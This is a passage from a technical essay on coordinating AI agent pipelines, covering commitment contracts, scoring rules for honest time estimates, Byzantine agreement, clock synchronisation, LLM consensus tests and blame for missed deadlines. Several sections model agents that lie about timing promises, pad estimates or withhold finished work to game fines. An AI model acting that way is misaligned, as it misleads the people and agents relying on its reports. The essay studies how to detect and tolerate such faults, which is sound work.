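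In their main example, a customer needs a job done and a worker can do it, but each may later get a better offer from someone else. The price of the customer's alternative is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the worker's alternative pays anything from 0 to 110. The customer expects to pay 50 elsewhere on average, so it will not agree to more than that, while the worker expects to earn 55 and will not accept less. No binding contract therefore suits both.

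On average, both sides do better with a contract that has a price of 52.5 and withdrawal fees of 30 for the customer and 20 for the worker than without it. Averaged over all possible offers, the customer pays about 45.8 and the worker earns about 61.7. If the customer finds another supplier for 10 and withdraws, it pays 10 + 30 = 40 instead of 52.5. A worker with another offer of 40 then gets 40 + 30 = 70 instead of 52.5, but a worker with another offer of only 15 gets 45.

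The fees can also make an agent wait when it should withdraw. In this example, the worker has to decide first. If it withdraws for another offer of 80, it keeps 60 after paying its fee, more than the contract price of 52.5. But there is a 22.5% chance the customer will withdraw instead, leaving the worker with 80 + 30 = 110. Staying is worth 0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5, or about 65, so the worker waits. It withdraws only for offers above about 87, although anything above 72.5 would cover its fee. Sandholm and Lesser proved that these contracts can beat binding ones despite this behaviour.

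Agents can use several procedures to withdraw from a contract, such as having both sides decide at once. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, found that these procedures all give the same expected total benefit if the price and fees are optimized for each. This no longer holds if the agents care about risk as well as average gains.

A fee for withdrawing a timing promise can encourage an agent to warn others early. If the research agent realises at 09:00 that it will miss its 10:00 deadline, it can pay a small fee to withdraw while the analyst still has time to find other figures. Sandholm and Lesser mention the option of a fee that rises towards the deadline, which gives the agent a reason not to wait.

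### Promises with a probability

An agent can also state the risk in its promise, so that others can plan for a failure. *Handling Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Commitments* (Xuan and Lesser, 1999) gives the example of a task that works 80% of the time but depends on an earlier task that also works 80% of the time. The promise should therefore state a 64% chance of success, along with a checkpoint, a time when the estimate may change. In the pipeline, the research agent could say "64% by 10:00, with news at 09:00". If the earlier task has succeeded by 09:00, the chance rises to 80%, and if it has failed, the agent withdraws the promise.

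*Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) studies promises that consist of a time and a minimum probability. An achievement promise says that something will become true by that time, such as "the table will be ready by 10:00". A maintenance promise says that something will stay true until that time, such as "the source will stay online until 10:00". The agent making the promise plans for both kinds in almost the same way, but the agent relying on it can lose far more with a maintenance promise.

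In their example, an agent starts at position 5 on a line from 0 to 14. It moves one position per step for up to 15 steps and earns a point for each step it spends at either end. Another agent controls a gate between positions 0 and 1.

In the achievement case, the gate starts closed, and the other agent promises to open it by step 9. The walker heads for the far end, which it can reach at step 9, one step earlier than if it waited for the gate. The gate opens at step 4, but by then the far end is closer. The walker earns 6 points, the same as if the gate had stayed closed, but it could have earned 10 by going left.

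In the maintenance case, the gate starts open, and the promise covers the first 7 steps with a stated probability of zero. The walker cautiously assumes that the gate will close at once and takes a step to the right. The gate is still open, so the walker's model now predicts that it will stay open until step 7, and the walker turns back. It reaches position 1 at step 6, just as the gate closes. The far end is 13 steps away and only 9 steps remain, so the walker earns nothing. It would have earned 6 points if the gate had been closed from the start.

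The usual cautious assumption fails for maintenance promises because the worst moment for a condition to end is just before somebody needs it. Zhang and colleagues use a probability of zero to make the effect as large as possible, but in simulations they also found no simple assumption that worked reliably across maintenance promises. Stating the probability at several times instead of one greatly reduced the losses. The research agent should therefore give separate probabilities that the source will still be online at 08:30, 09:00 and 10:00. A lease avoids the problem by ruling out changes until it expires.

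### Fines that reward an honest estimate

A stated probability is useful only if the agent believes it. The scheduler can encourage honesty by charging the agent the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the agent keeps the promise and 0 if it does not. An agent that believes its chance is 64% expects a charge of 0.23 if it says so, and 0.30 if it claims 90%. The scheduler can't tell from a single failure whether the stated probability was false, but over many promises an agent that misstates its probabilities can expect to be charged more than if it had been honest.

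For a finishing time, the scheduler can turn the quantile rule for padding into a scoring rule. If an agent promises time *q* and finishes at *t*, it pays

*a* × max(0, *t* − *q*) + *b* × max(0, *q* − *t*).

With *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, the best promise is again the shortest one the agent expects to keep at least 90% of the time. Suppose it expects a job to take 40 minutes with probability 50%, 60 minutes with probability 35%, and 120 minutes with probability 15%. Its honest answer is 120 minutes, because the chance of finishing within 60 minutes is only 85%.

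| Promise (minutes) | Expected fine | Expected charge under the revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 171 | 230 |
| 60 | 91 | 150 |
| 120 | 61 | 120 |
| 150 | 91 | 150 |

If the agent controls when it delivers, this fine rewards padded estimates instead of honest ones. An agent that promises 120 minutes and finishes in 40 owes 80, but it can avoid the fine by holding the result until minute 120.

The revised rule charges *b* for every minute promised and *a* + *b* for every minute late. The total differs from the original fine by *b* × *t*, which does not depend on the promise, so the best promise is still 120. But the agent no longer saves anything by holding back a finished result. A small extra charge for each minute until delivery would give it a reason to deliver early, again without changing the best promise. As with Nisan and Ronen's bonus, the scheduler would have to check the work,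 because faster delivery may mean a worse table.

### Do language-model agents respond?

These rules assume that agents know their own chances and try to maximise their payoff. Payments can get an agent to report what it believes, but they cannot correct a mistaken belief. In AgentTime, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times too long with nothing at stake, and a fine would not give Sol information about how fast it works.

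Such errors can also make an auction unprofitable for honest agents. Suppose ten agents each need 60 minutes for a job, and each one's forecast is equally likely to be 30 or 120. If they all report their forecasts under MinWork, there is a 99% chance that at least two will report 30. The winner is then paid 30 for 60 minutes of work. It would do better to ignore its forecast and report its average time, but it needs a record of past runs to know that average.

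Two experiments from 2026 suggest that language models respond to rewards. In Nishimoto and colleagues' games, agents told to maximise their own reward exploited partners that reacted slowly. Ma and colleagues used rewards in training to change how a model used its time. Neither experiment paid agents for accurate time estimates or fined them for bad ones. The results make it plausible that a fine would change what an agent promises, but not that it would make the promise more honest. A manager can test whether an agent responds to fines as the theory predicts by changing them from 9 and 1 to 1 and 1, which should move the promise from the 90% time to the median.

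Nisan and Ronen expected computers on the internet to act in their owners' interest, and the owner of an AI agent pays any fine. The agent has no money of its own, and a new session has no record of earlier fines unless somebody includes them in the instructions. The owner can respond by changing the instructions, retraining the model or adding a margin in ordinary code. When agents from different companies work together, the theory therefore fits the owners better than the models.

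Inside one company, a fine only moves money between accounts. It can still influence an agent if the company uses the resulting score in the agent's instructions or training. The company can also give more work to agents with good scores, which improves the schedule even if the scores don't change how the agents behave.

Every rule here also needs a scheduler that all sides trust to collect the reports and pay as announced. Nisan and Ronen treated this scheduler as a black box and left open how agents could do its job among themselves. Without such a scheduler, an agent could report 30 minutes to one colleague and 50 to another, and the two colleagues would work out different schedules.

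## Can agents agree on a schedule when some are faulty or lying?

Suppose the pipeline has no trusted scheduler. The research agent tells the analyst that its table will be ready at 10:00 but tells the publishing agent 11:00. The analyst plans to finish its report at 12:00. The publishing agent allows two hours for the analysis and moves the noon post to 13:00. Both plans make sense given what each agent heard, and the agents may not notice the conflict until the finished report has sat unused for an hour.

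The research agent may be lying, or it may have revised its estimate between the two messages. Either way, this is a Byzantine fault, which is harder to handle than a crash because each message is believable on its own.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commanding general who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

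In the pipeline, the research agent is the commander and its promised time is the order. The other two agents can compare what they heard, but this does not tell the analyst who is lying:

| | If the research agent lies | If the publishing agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent tells the analyst | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Research agent tells the publishing agent | 11:00 | 10:00 |
| Publishing agent tells the analyst that it heard | 11:00 | 11:00 |

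The analyst receives the same two messages in both cases. If the publishing agent is lying, the analyst has to use 10:00, because an honest research agent promised that time. The analyst can't tell the cases apart, so it has to use 10:00 in both. By the same reasoning, the publishing agent has to use 11:00 whenever the research agent tells it 11:00. So when the research agent lies, the other two use different times. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often mislead, but a rigorous proof confirms the result.

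Agreeing only on a rough time, such as "about 10:00", does not get agents around the problem. Suppose three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, had a method that always got the loyal lieutenants to attack within 10 minutes of each other, and within 10 minutes of a loyal commander's stated time. They could then settle a yes-or-no question by having the commander send 1:00 for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. One with a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. Two loyal lieutenants would have times within 10 minutes of each other, so one could not attack while the other retreated. But three generals cannot settle a yes-or-no question when one of them is a traitor, so no such method exists.

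To tolerate *f* liars, a group needs more than 3*f* members. If six agents could tolerate two liars, then three computers running two agents each could tolerate one faulty computer, since it would control only two agents. But three members cannot tolerate one liar, so six agents cannot tolerate two.

Four agents are enough for one liar. With a checking agent added to the pipeline, the procedure is as follows:

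1. The research agent sends its promised time to the analyst, the publishing agent and the checker.
2. Each of these three passes on what it received to the other two.
3. Each of them now has three times and uses the median.

If the publishing agent falsely passes on 11:00, the analyst has 10:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and uses 10:00. If the research agent sends the other three agents different times (10:00, 10:30 and 11:00), they all end up with the same three times and settle on 10:30. They now share a schedule, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the table will exist at 10:30.

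Announcing one time also takes nine messages, or 36 if all four agents make a promise. With seven agents and up to two liars, one promise takes 156 messages unless the agents combine some of them. A team that uses timing promises to save messages would lose much of that saving.

The procedure also needs enough separate routes between agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites the general condition that splitting the network must require removing more than 2*f* members. Many pipelines are simple chains. If the research agent can reach the publishing agent only through the analyst, the analyst can change any message between them, and no procedure without signatures can tolerate even one liar.

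### What signatures change

A digital signature is a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can check. If the research agent signs its promises, the publishing agent can no longer falsely claim that it promised 11:00. If the research agent signs a different time for each of the other two agents, they exchange copies and see that the promises conflict. They can then apply a rule chosen beforehand, such as taking the later time or using yesterday's figures.

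Lamport and colleagues proved that with signatures the honest members can agree on what a sender promised however many liars there are, as long as they can reach each other without going through a liar. Three agents can therefore tolerate one liar. If the group chooses a time by vote, the honest members still need a majority. Each promise also needs a number or a date so that a liar can't pass off yesterday's signed "ready at 10:00" as today's.

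Signatures help this much only when delays have a known limit, because the analyst has to know when it has received every message. With the limits used earlier for null messages (5 minutes for delivery and 1 minute between clocks), a promise sent at 08:00 has to arrive by 08:06, and a copy relayed by another agent by 08:12. Each additional liar the group wants to tolerate adds six minutes.

Without such a limit, the analyst cannot tell whether a silent publishing agent is lying or only slow, and the two may act on different signed promises before they compare copies. A partially synchronous group therefore needs more than 3*f* members even with signatures.

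*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) applies these ideas to language models in a system called DecentLLMs. Some agents write answers and others score them. The agents sign their messages, and a broadcast procedure stops a liar from sending different versions to different agents. The design assumes a known maximum delay on the network. Because models differ in how long they take to answer, Jo and Park advise a cautious timeout for the answering stage, so an agent that never answers can make the others wait a long time. For a schedule, an ordinary program could sign, relay and compare the promises, so the delay limit would not have to include a call to a language model.

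### Keeping clocks in step

A promise of 10:00 also requires clocks that roughly agree, and a faulty clock causes the same problem as a lying general. *Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults* (Lamport and Melliar-Smith, 1985) gives an example with three clocks. Two working processes have clocks that read 1:00 and 2:00. The third clock is faulty and shows 0:00 to the first process and 3:00 to the second. Each working process sees one clock an hour behind its own and one an hour ahead, so it has no reason to adjust its own clock.

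With more than 3*f* clocks, a simple averaging method works if the clocks start out roughly in step. Suppose working clocks never differ by more than 60 seconds. Each agent reads all the clocks, replaces any reading more than 60 seconds from its own with its own time, and sets its clock to the average. Two honest agents use the same reading for every working clock. For a faulty clock, their readings can differ by up to 180 seconds, because each accepts anything within 60 seconds of its own time and their own times may be 60 seconds apart. In a group of four with one faulty clock, the averages differ by at most 180/4 = 45 seconds, so the clocks have moved closer. In a group of three, the limit is 180/3 = 60 seconds, which is no improvement. (The calculation ignores small errors in reading the clocks.)

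Dolev, Halpern and Strong proved in *On the possibility and impossibility of achieving clock synchronization* that, without signatures, no method can keep clocks in step with each other and with real time if a third or more of the members are faulty. With signatures, it is possible as long as fewer than half are faulty. For that case, Lenzen and Loss (2022), in *Optimal Clock Synchronization with Signatures*, found a method about as precise as if nothing were faulty, but it assumes that even a liar's messages take at least a known minimum time to arrive. Without that minimum, precision is lower. For example, if messages take at most five minutes and a liar's messages may arrive instantly, no method that tolerates a third or more faulty members can guarantee an average error below 3 minutes 20 seconds.

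Clocks cannot match perfectly even when all of them work. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Clock Synchronization with Optimal Precision* (2016) cites a lower limit of (1 − 1/*n*)*U* on how closely *n* clocks can be matched when message delays vary by *U*. For four agents and delays that vary by ten seconds, the limit is 7.5 seconds, which hardly matters for promises made to the minute. Most teams can avoid the problem by taking the time from a server they trust, and conflicting promises are more likely to cause trouble.

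### Tests with language models

The theorems establish when a reliable procedure exists, but not whether language models that simply talk to each other will find one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a game much like agreeing on a time. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent sent all the others a number and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. A group succeeded if two thirds of its members voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers. No honest agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

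The researchers used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. In 600 games without liars, only 41.6% succeeded.

| Games without liars | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions that mention possible liars | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions that do not mention them | 75.4% |

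An ordinary program could win each of these games in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number, but the agents had no such rule. The warning about liars made honest agents less successful even in games without liars.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one liar made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of rounds and seldom settled on a bad number, so in consensus terms they lost liveness more than safety. This happened even though the liars had to send everyone the same message, and so could not use the conflicting messages that make Byzantine faults so difficult.

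Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 15 honest agents. At one setting, the honest agents agreed in 7 of 10 games without liars, 1 of 10 with two liars and 3 of 10 with four. A group this large could in theory tolerate seven liars. The researchers then had a program remove the highest and lowest numbers before each agent read the rest, taking as many from each end as there were liars. The agents then agreed in all 10 games with two liars and all 10 with four. The filter also worked when it removed more numbers than necessary. With no liars and six numbers removed from each end, agreement rose from 60% to 100%.

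The liars in this experiment pushed towards the ends of the range and did not know about the filter. A liar who proposed plausible numbers could get past it. In a pipeline, a filter would remove a promise of 03:00 but might keep a false promise of 10:20.

Stronger models do better in some conditions but not all. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) compared seven models, and their results differed widely. The open models reached consensus only if agents could message the whole group or a majority agreed from the start. ChatGPT 5.6-sol, a much more capable model than those in the two number games, never reached consensus in a network of tight clusters with few links between them when the agents could not communicate. No published test seems to cover how the strongest current models cope with a member that tells different agents different things. Until one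 does, a pipeline should let models propose times and leave the agreement procedure to ordinary code.

### When agents change their minds

Honest agents may also agree and then reconsider. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* gives the example of three agents that answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. An immediate majority vote would choose 17, which is wrong. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one switches to 13, making it the majority answer. Agents planning a schedule can also change their minds as they learn more about each other's work, so they need a rule for when the schedule is final.

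The paper's system, Aegean, accepts an answer when enough agents have supported it for enough rounds in a row. With three agents, it usually requires support from two of them for two rounds. In the example, the answer 17 leads in the first round and 13 in the second, so the count starts again. If 13 still leads in the third round, the system accepts it. On school mathematics problems, accepting an answer after one round gave 85% accuracy, and requiring two rounds gave about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy.

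Once enough agents agree, Aegean cancels the work of the rest. This saves a lot of time because the slowest model in a round can take far longer than the fastest. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. Leaving out one slow model would not have prevented the delay, since different models were slowest in different rounds. The table compares Aegean with a system that waits for all agents, with both using commercial models.

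| Problems | Waiting for all agents (seconds) | Aegean (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 49.2 | 8.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.2 | 13.8 |
| AIME | 72.5 | 26.4 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 543.6 | 198.8 |

This gain comes partly from ignoring stragglers and partly from stopping after fewer rounds. In tests, Aegean's accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of that of the system that waits.

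The paper's proof of correctness assumes that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Its test does not fully support this assumption. After reading solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the smaller Llama 3.1-8B improved from 3% to 54.4% on AIME, still below DeepSeek-R1's 70%.

The proof also assumes that agents fail only by stopping. Suppose a group of three accepts any time that two agents support. A lying research agent could support 10:00 with the analyst and 11:00 with the publishing agent, and those two would then accept different times. In a group of four that requires three supporters, any two sets of supporters have at least two agents in common. If only one agent lies, at least one of those shared agents is honest and will not support both times. Protection against liars therefore requires waiting for more agents, which loses some of the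 time saved.

### When every agent makes the same move

A group of agents can fail even if none of them lies, crashes or changes its mind. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for another, which is called a deadlock. *DPBench* also counts a game as deadlocked if it reaches the 30-step limit before everyone has eaten enough.

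When the agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate, the deadlock rates were as follows:

| Agent | Games that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |

With only 20 or 30 games per row, the gap between GPT-5.2 and random moves could be due to chance. The other models clearly did worse than random. Five copies of one model in identical positions tend to make the same choice, which is the worst thing they can do in this game.

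Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to prevent deadlock, but only with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Change | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to sometimes wait a turn or two before taking a fork | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered ones the left | 0% |
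| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

The rule about odd and even numbers worked best overall, producing 0.73 meals per step without any messages. Three rounds of messages produced 0.56 and required four to five times as many model calls, while random waiting produced 0.28. A schedule can provide the same kind of rule by fixing in advance which agent uses a shared file first.

Simply taking turns was less reliable. It eliminated deadlock for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama, but Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of games and Grok 4.1 in 25%. Taking turns works only if each agent acts during its turn, and Claude in particular kept choosing to wait until time ran out.

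### Words without a fixed meaning

Agreement procedures compare values, so it has to be clear whether two values are the same. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out that language-model agents exchange ordinary sentences with no guaranteed format, and that the meaning can drift from one round to the next without an obvious error at any step.

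"The table will be ready at 10:00" could mean that the research agent will have finished, that the file will be in the folder, or that somebody will have checked it. The agents may also be using different time zones. If the checker passes the promise on as "data around ten", a program that compares the exact words will find a conflict although both agents are honest. The program can also miss a real conflict, which is worse. A signature proves which words the research agent sent but not what they meant, so the analyst and the publishing agent can hold identical signed copies of the sentence and still plan for different events.

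A structured record like the one Nguyen and colleagues tested would reduce this problem if it also stated the time zone. The agents would sign and compare the record, and use sentences only to explain it.

### Copies that fail together

The rule of more than 3*f* members gives the number of faults a group can tolerate, not the number to expect. Like agents that share a provider, copies of one model can fail together, for example by misreading the same instruction or being misled by the same web page.

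Suppose each agent gives a wrong time in 5% of runs. In one column of the table below, these errors are independent. In the other, all the agents make the same error in 2% of runs, and their remaining errors are independent.

| Group | Faults it can tolerate | Too many faults, independent errors | Too many faults, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents | 1 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 7 agents | 2 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
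| 13 agents | 4 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Adding agents makes independent errors almost harmless, but the risk cannot fall below 2% because all the agents are wrong in 2% of runs. Checking for disagreement doesn't catch these failures, since the agents all agree.

Some evidence suggests that language models share errors. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle. Each agent started from the answer one human participant had given before the discussion. In matched comparisons, groups of agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. When Shao changed the puzzle so that a memorised answer would not help, groups of agents in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers, even though they had started with different views.

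Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) took 240 decisions by Gemini 2.0 Flash in a game about forming conventions and gave two other models the same information. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Gemini's choice 95.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 94.2%, when chance would give 10%. This measures how often the models agreed, not how often they made the same mistakes, and the game's history may often have made one choice obvious. Still, the result suggests that designers should measure how often different models fail on the same cases before treating them as independent.

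Four copies of a model with the same instructions tend to share the model's errors, so for those errors they count as closer to one member than to four. Signatures do not change this, because every copy will honestly sign the same wrong time. A small program that checks whether the file exists and has the expected number of rows is more independent than a fifth copy, although it cannot judge whether the figures are right.

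## When a deadline is missed, can anyone prove who is to blame?

If the research agent signs both "ready at 10:00" and "ready at 11:00" under the same promise number, the two messages alone prove that it contradicted itself. Anyone can check them later without knowing how the network behaved that morning.

A missing table leaves no proof of who is to blame. The research agent may have withheld it, the network may have delayed it, or the analyst may have received it and then denied receiving it. The publishing agent knows only that no report has arrived, so it can't tell which of these happened.

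### What signed messages can prove

*SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) reviews research on Tendermint, a consensus protocol used by many blockchains. Tendermint's validators sign their votes, and a block needs votes from more than two thirds of the voting power. If two conflicting blocks both get enough votes in the same round, validators with more than a third of the voting power must have signed votes for both. The signatures identify these validators, who lose some of the money they deposited to take part.

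This works only within a single round. A validator that has committed to one block may support another in a later round if it has seen enough votes for the second block. Switching without seeing those votes breaks the rules, but the validator's signed votes look the same either way, and Tendermint does not punish it. A research agent may also revise its estimate honestly, so two different signed times are a provable contradiction only if every promise has a version number and the agent must give everyone the same time for each version.

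Withheld votes leave no evidence, so some blockchains set a threshold for missed votes instead. A chain built with the Cosmos SDK, a common toolkit for building on Tendermint, removes any validator whose votes appear in too few recent blocks, and may take part of its deposit. This record can be wrong, because the validator that proposes the next block chooses which of the previous block's votes to include, as long as it includes more than two thirds. It can therefore make a validator that voted on time look absent.

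### When blame for silence is provable

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and Zanolini, 2025) works out when a group can prove who caused a stall, meaning that a transaction is still unconfirmed after a set deadline. Partial synchrony is too weak an assumption for this, because anyone accused can always blame the network. The paper therefore assumes that, over any sufficiently long stretch, the network is unreliable for at most a fraction *x* of the time. The rest of the time, every message arrives within a known limit, but nobody is told which periods are reliable.

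They proved that blame can be established if *x* is below one half and fewer than half of the members are dishonest. Neither limit can be relaxed for protocols that stay consistent through long delays and tolerate as many faults as theory allows. The proof of guilt is a set of signed accusations from more than half of the members. It is needed only when at least a third are dishonest, since fewer cannot stall a protocol like Tendermint.

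Their method adds four steps to Tendermint:

1. Members cast an extra vote in each round if all the transactions they were waiting for at its start have gone through. A long run of rounds without enough of these votes signals a stall.
2. Each member keeps signing and broadcasting a record of the messages it has received and when. A record blames a colleague for a missing vote only if, on a reliable network, that colleague must have had everything it needed to cast it.
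3. The method groups rounds into periods long enough that most include an honest leader, and lists the members that enough records blame in each period.
4. It convicts any member that is on the list for more than a fraction *x* of the periods in a long window.

The second step protects a member that could not act because another member was late. It also slows the protocol, because members must wait long enough to determine what the others have received. A round lasts twelve times the maximum message delay, even when messages arrive much faster.

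Suppose a group of 90 is designed for up to 40 dishonest members. A member goes on a period's list if at least 50 members blame it in their records. In a reliable period, honest members never blame each other, so an innocent member gets at most 40 accusations and stays off the list. If the group stalls in a reliable period with an honest leader, at least 30 members must have withheld votes, and every honest member blames them in its record. Innocent members can get on the list only in unreliable periods, and there are too few of those to convict them.

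Dishonest members might try to avoid blame by taking turns being silent, so the method discards periods whose lists are too short or share too few names with the others. Two reliable periods each list at least 30 of the same 40 dishonest members, so they share at least 20 names. The method keeps an unreliable period only if its list shares at least 20 names with a reliable period's list, so it also names at least 20 dishonest members.

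If *x* is 1/4, the lists therefore name an average of at least 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 20 = 27.5 dishonest members per period. A convicted member may be on every list, but an unconvicted one is on at most a quarter of them. If the method convicts *c* of the 40, then

*c* + (40 − *c*)/4 ≥ 27.5,

so *c* is at least 24. For *n* members and a design limit of *m* dishonest ones, the general guarantee is

*m* − ⌊(1 + *x*)(*m* − *n*/3)/(1 − *x*)⌋,

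where the half-brackets mean rounding down. (This leaves out a small allowance for periods without an honest leader.) The table applies the formula to a group of 90.

| Unreliable share of time | Designed for 35 dishonest | Designed for 40 | Designed for 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1/4 | 27 | 24 | 21 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 22 | 14 | 8 |

Even on a perfect network, no method can guarantee to identify more than 30 dishonest members, because 30 silent members are enough to cause a stall and the other dishonest members can behave correctly. At *x* = 1/3, the 20 in the middle column is also the best possible guarantee for Tendermint and similar protocols, whatever method they use to assign blame.

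Proof can take days. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden suggest that a window of tens of hours would be realistic on the internet. The deadline falls one window after a transaction is submitted, and proof may come two windows after that. With a 20-hour window, the group might have its proof 60 hours after submission. That is soon enough to remove a bad member, but far too late to save a post due at noon.

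Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi point out that if more transactions are waiting than fit into one block, honest members withhold the extra votes, and the method reports a stall while the chain is still making progress. They suggest that members should withhold the vote only when a transaction is past its own deadline. A pipeline's alarm should likewise respond only to overdue promises, not to all unfinished work.

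### Why both limits are needed

If half of the members may be dishonest, the two halves can accuse each other. Suppose 45 of the 90 members stop communicating with the other 45. Each half then has records of the other's silence. Even if the network never fails, the dishonest half can assemble any proof that the honest half can, with the names reversed.

The limit on time has a similar explanation. Suppose the research agent is silent from 08:00 to 10:00 and the analyst from 10:00 to 12:00, and a group of witnesses hears from each of them only in the other two hours. Two explanations fit:

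| | 08:00–10:00 | 10:00–12:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The research agent is dishonest | It withholds its messages | The network cuts off the analyst |
| The analyst is dishonest | The network cuts off the research agent | It withholds its messages |

The witnesses receive the same messages at the same times in both cases, so any evidence for blaming a guilty research agent in the first would equally support blaming an innocent one in the second. In each case, the network is unreliable for exactly half of the morning. If it could be unreliable for at most 40% of the morning, or 96 minutes, network problems could not explain all of either two-hour silence.

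### Silence towards only a few members

A dishonest member can also send its messages to most members and withhold them from a few. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proved that the rest of the group cannot tell whether this happened or the few received the messages and lied about it. This is true even on a perfect network, because members don't see the traffic between other members. If up to *f* members may be lying, *f* complaints could all be false, so proof requires complaints from at least *f* + 1 members.

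In practice, the group needs more than *f* + 1 complaints to accuse a member, because honest members also complain when messages get lost. With 2% of messages lost, a rule requiring only *f* + 1 complaints would have falsely accused 91.2% of the honest members. Requiring complaints from a majority reduced this to 0.002%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a conviction rule over many rounds with 46 members in Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo, 15 of them dishonest. By their measure, 10% of the rounds were unreliable. When a single round of majority blame was enough to convict, the rule convicted all 15 dishonest members and 10 honest ones. When it required majority blame in more than 16% of rounds, it convicted no honest members, but when the threshold was 49%, it convicted nobody.

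These convictions are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. In another test, the group had 20 dishonest members, the most its settings allowed, and the rule required blame in more than 20% of rounds to convict a member. The rule convicted one or seven honest members, depending on how the dishonest members chose when to be silent, because the network had effectively been less reliable than the setting assumed. A group that underestimates *x* can therefore produce a valid-looking proof against an innocent member.

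### Penalties without proof

Ethereum penalises absent validators without establishing why they are absent. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) formally describes this penalty, called the "inactivity leak". Ethereum makes blocks permanent when validators holding more than two thirds of the total deposits vote for them. If too many validators are absent, blocks stop becoming permanent. After four epochs of this, or about 26 minutes, the leak begins to reduce the deposits of absent validators until the active ones hold two thirds of the total again.

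Each validator has an inactivity score, which rises by 4 for every epoch it misses during a leak and falls by 1 for every epoch it attends, but never below zero. In each epoch, it loses

score × deposit / 2²⁶.

Because the score keeps rising, the losses start small and accelerate. A validator that begins with a score of zero and a deposit of 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, would lose about 0.05 ether after a day of continuous absence, 2.3 after a week and 8.2 after two weeks. A validator that misses only one epoch in five loses almost nothing, because its score falls back to zero after each miss.

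Ethereum's inactivity leak penalizes an honest validator with a broken connection exactly as it penalizes one that deliberately withholds its votes. Ethereum reserves its harsher penalty, which includes expulsion, for provable violations such as contradictory votes. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call the leak a heuristic without clear guarantees and propose proofs of guilt as a more precise alternative.

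Penalising absence can also do damage. If a network failure splits the validators into two groups, each group treats the other as absent and reduces the other's deposits in its own version of the record. Eventually each group has a two-thirds majority in its own version, and the two groups can make conflicting blocks permanent. Pavloff and colleagues show that dishonest validators could speed this up, but consider it unlikely in practice, mainly because the split would have to last so long. Ethereum's first leak occurred in May 2023.

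A company that assigns work within its own pipeline based on agents' punctuality does not need to prove intent. Proof matters more when a missed deadline costs another company money, because the owner of the late agent can blame the network, the model provider or the agent that claims to have received nothing.

### What this means for AI agents

Nobody seems to have tested accountable liveness on AI agents, so the rest of this section is inference from the theorems. The theorems concern groups whose members all vote on the same question and send their votes to everyone, and most agent pipelines are built differently.

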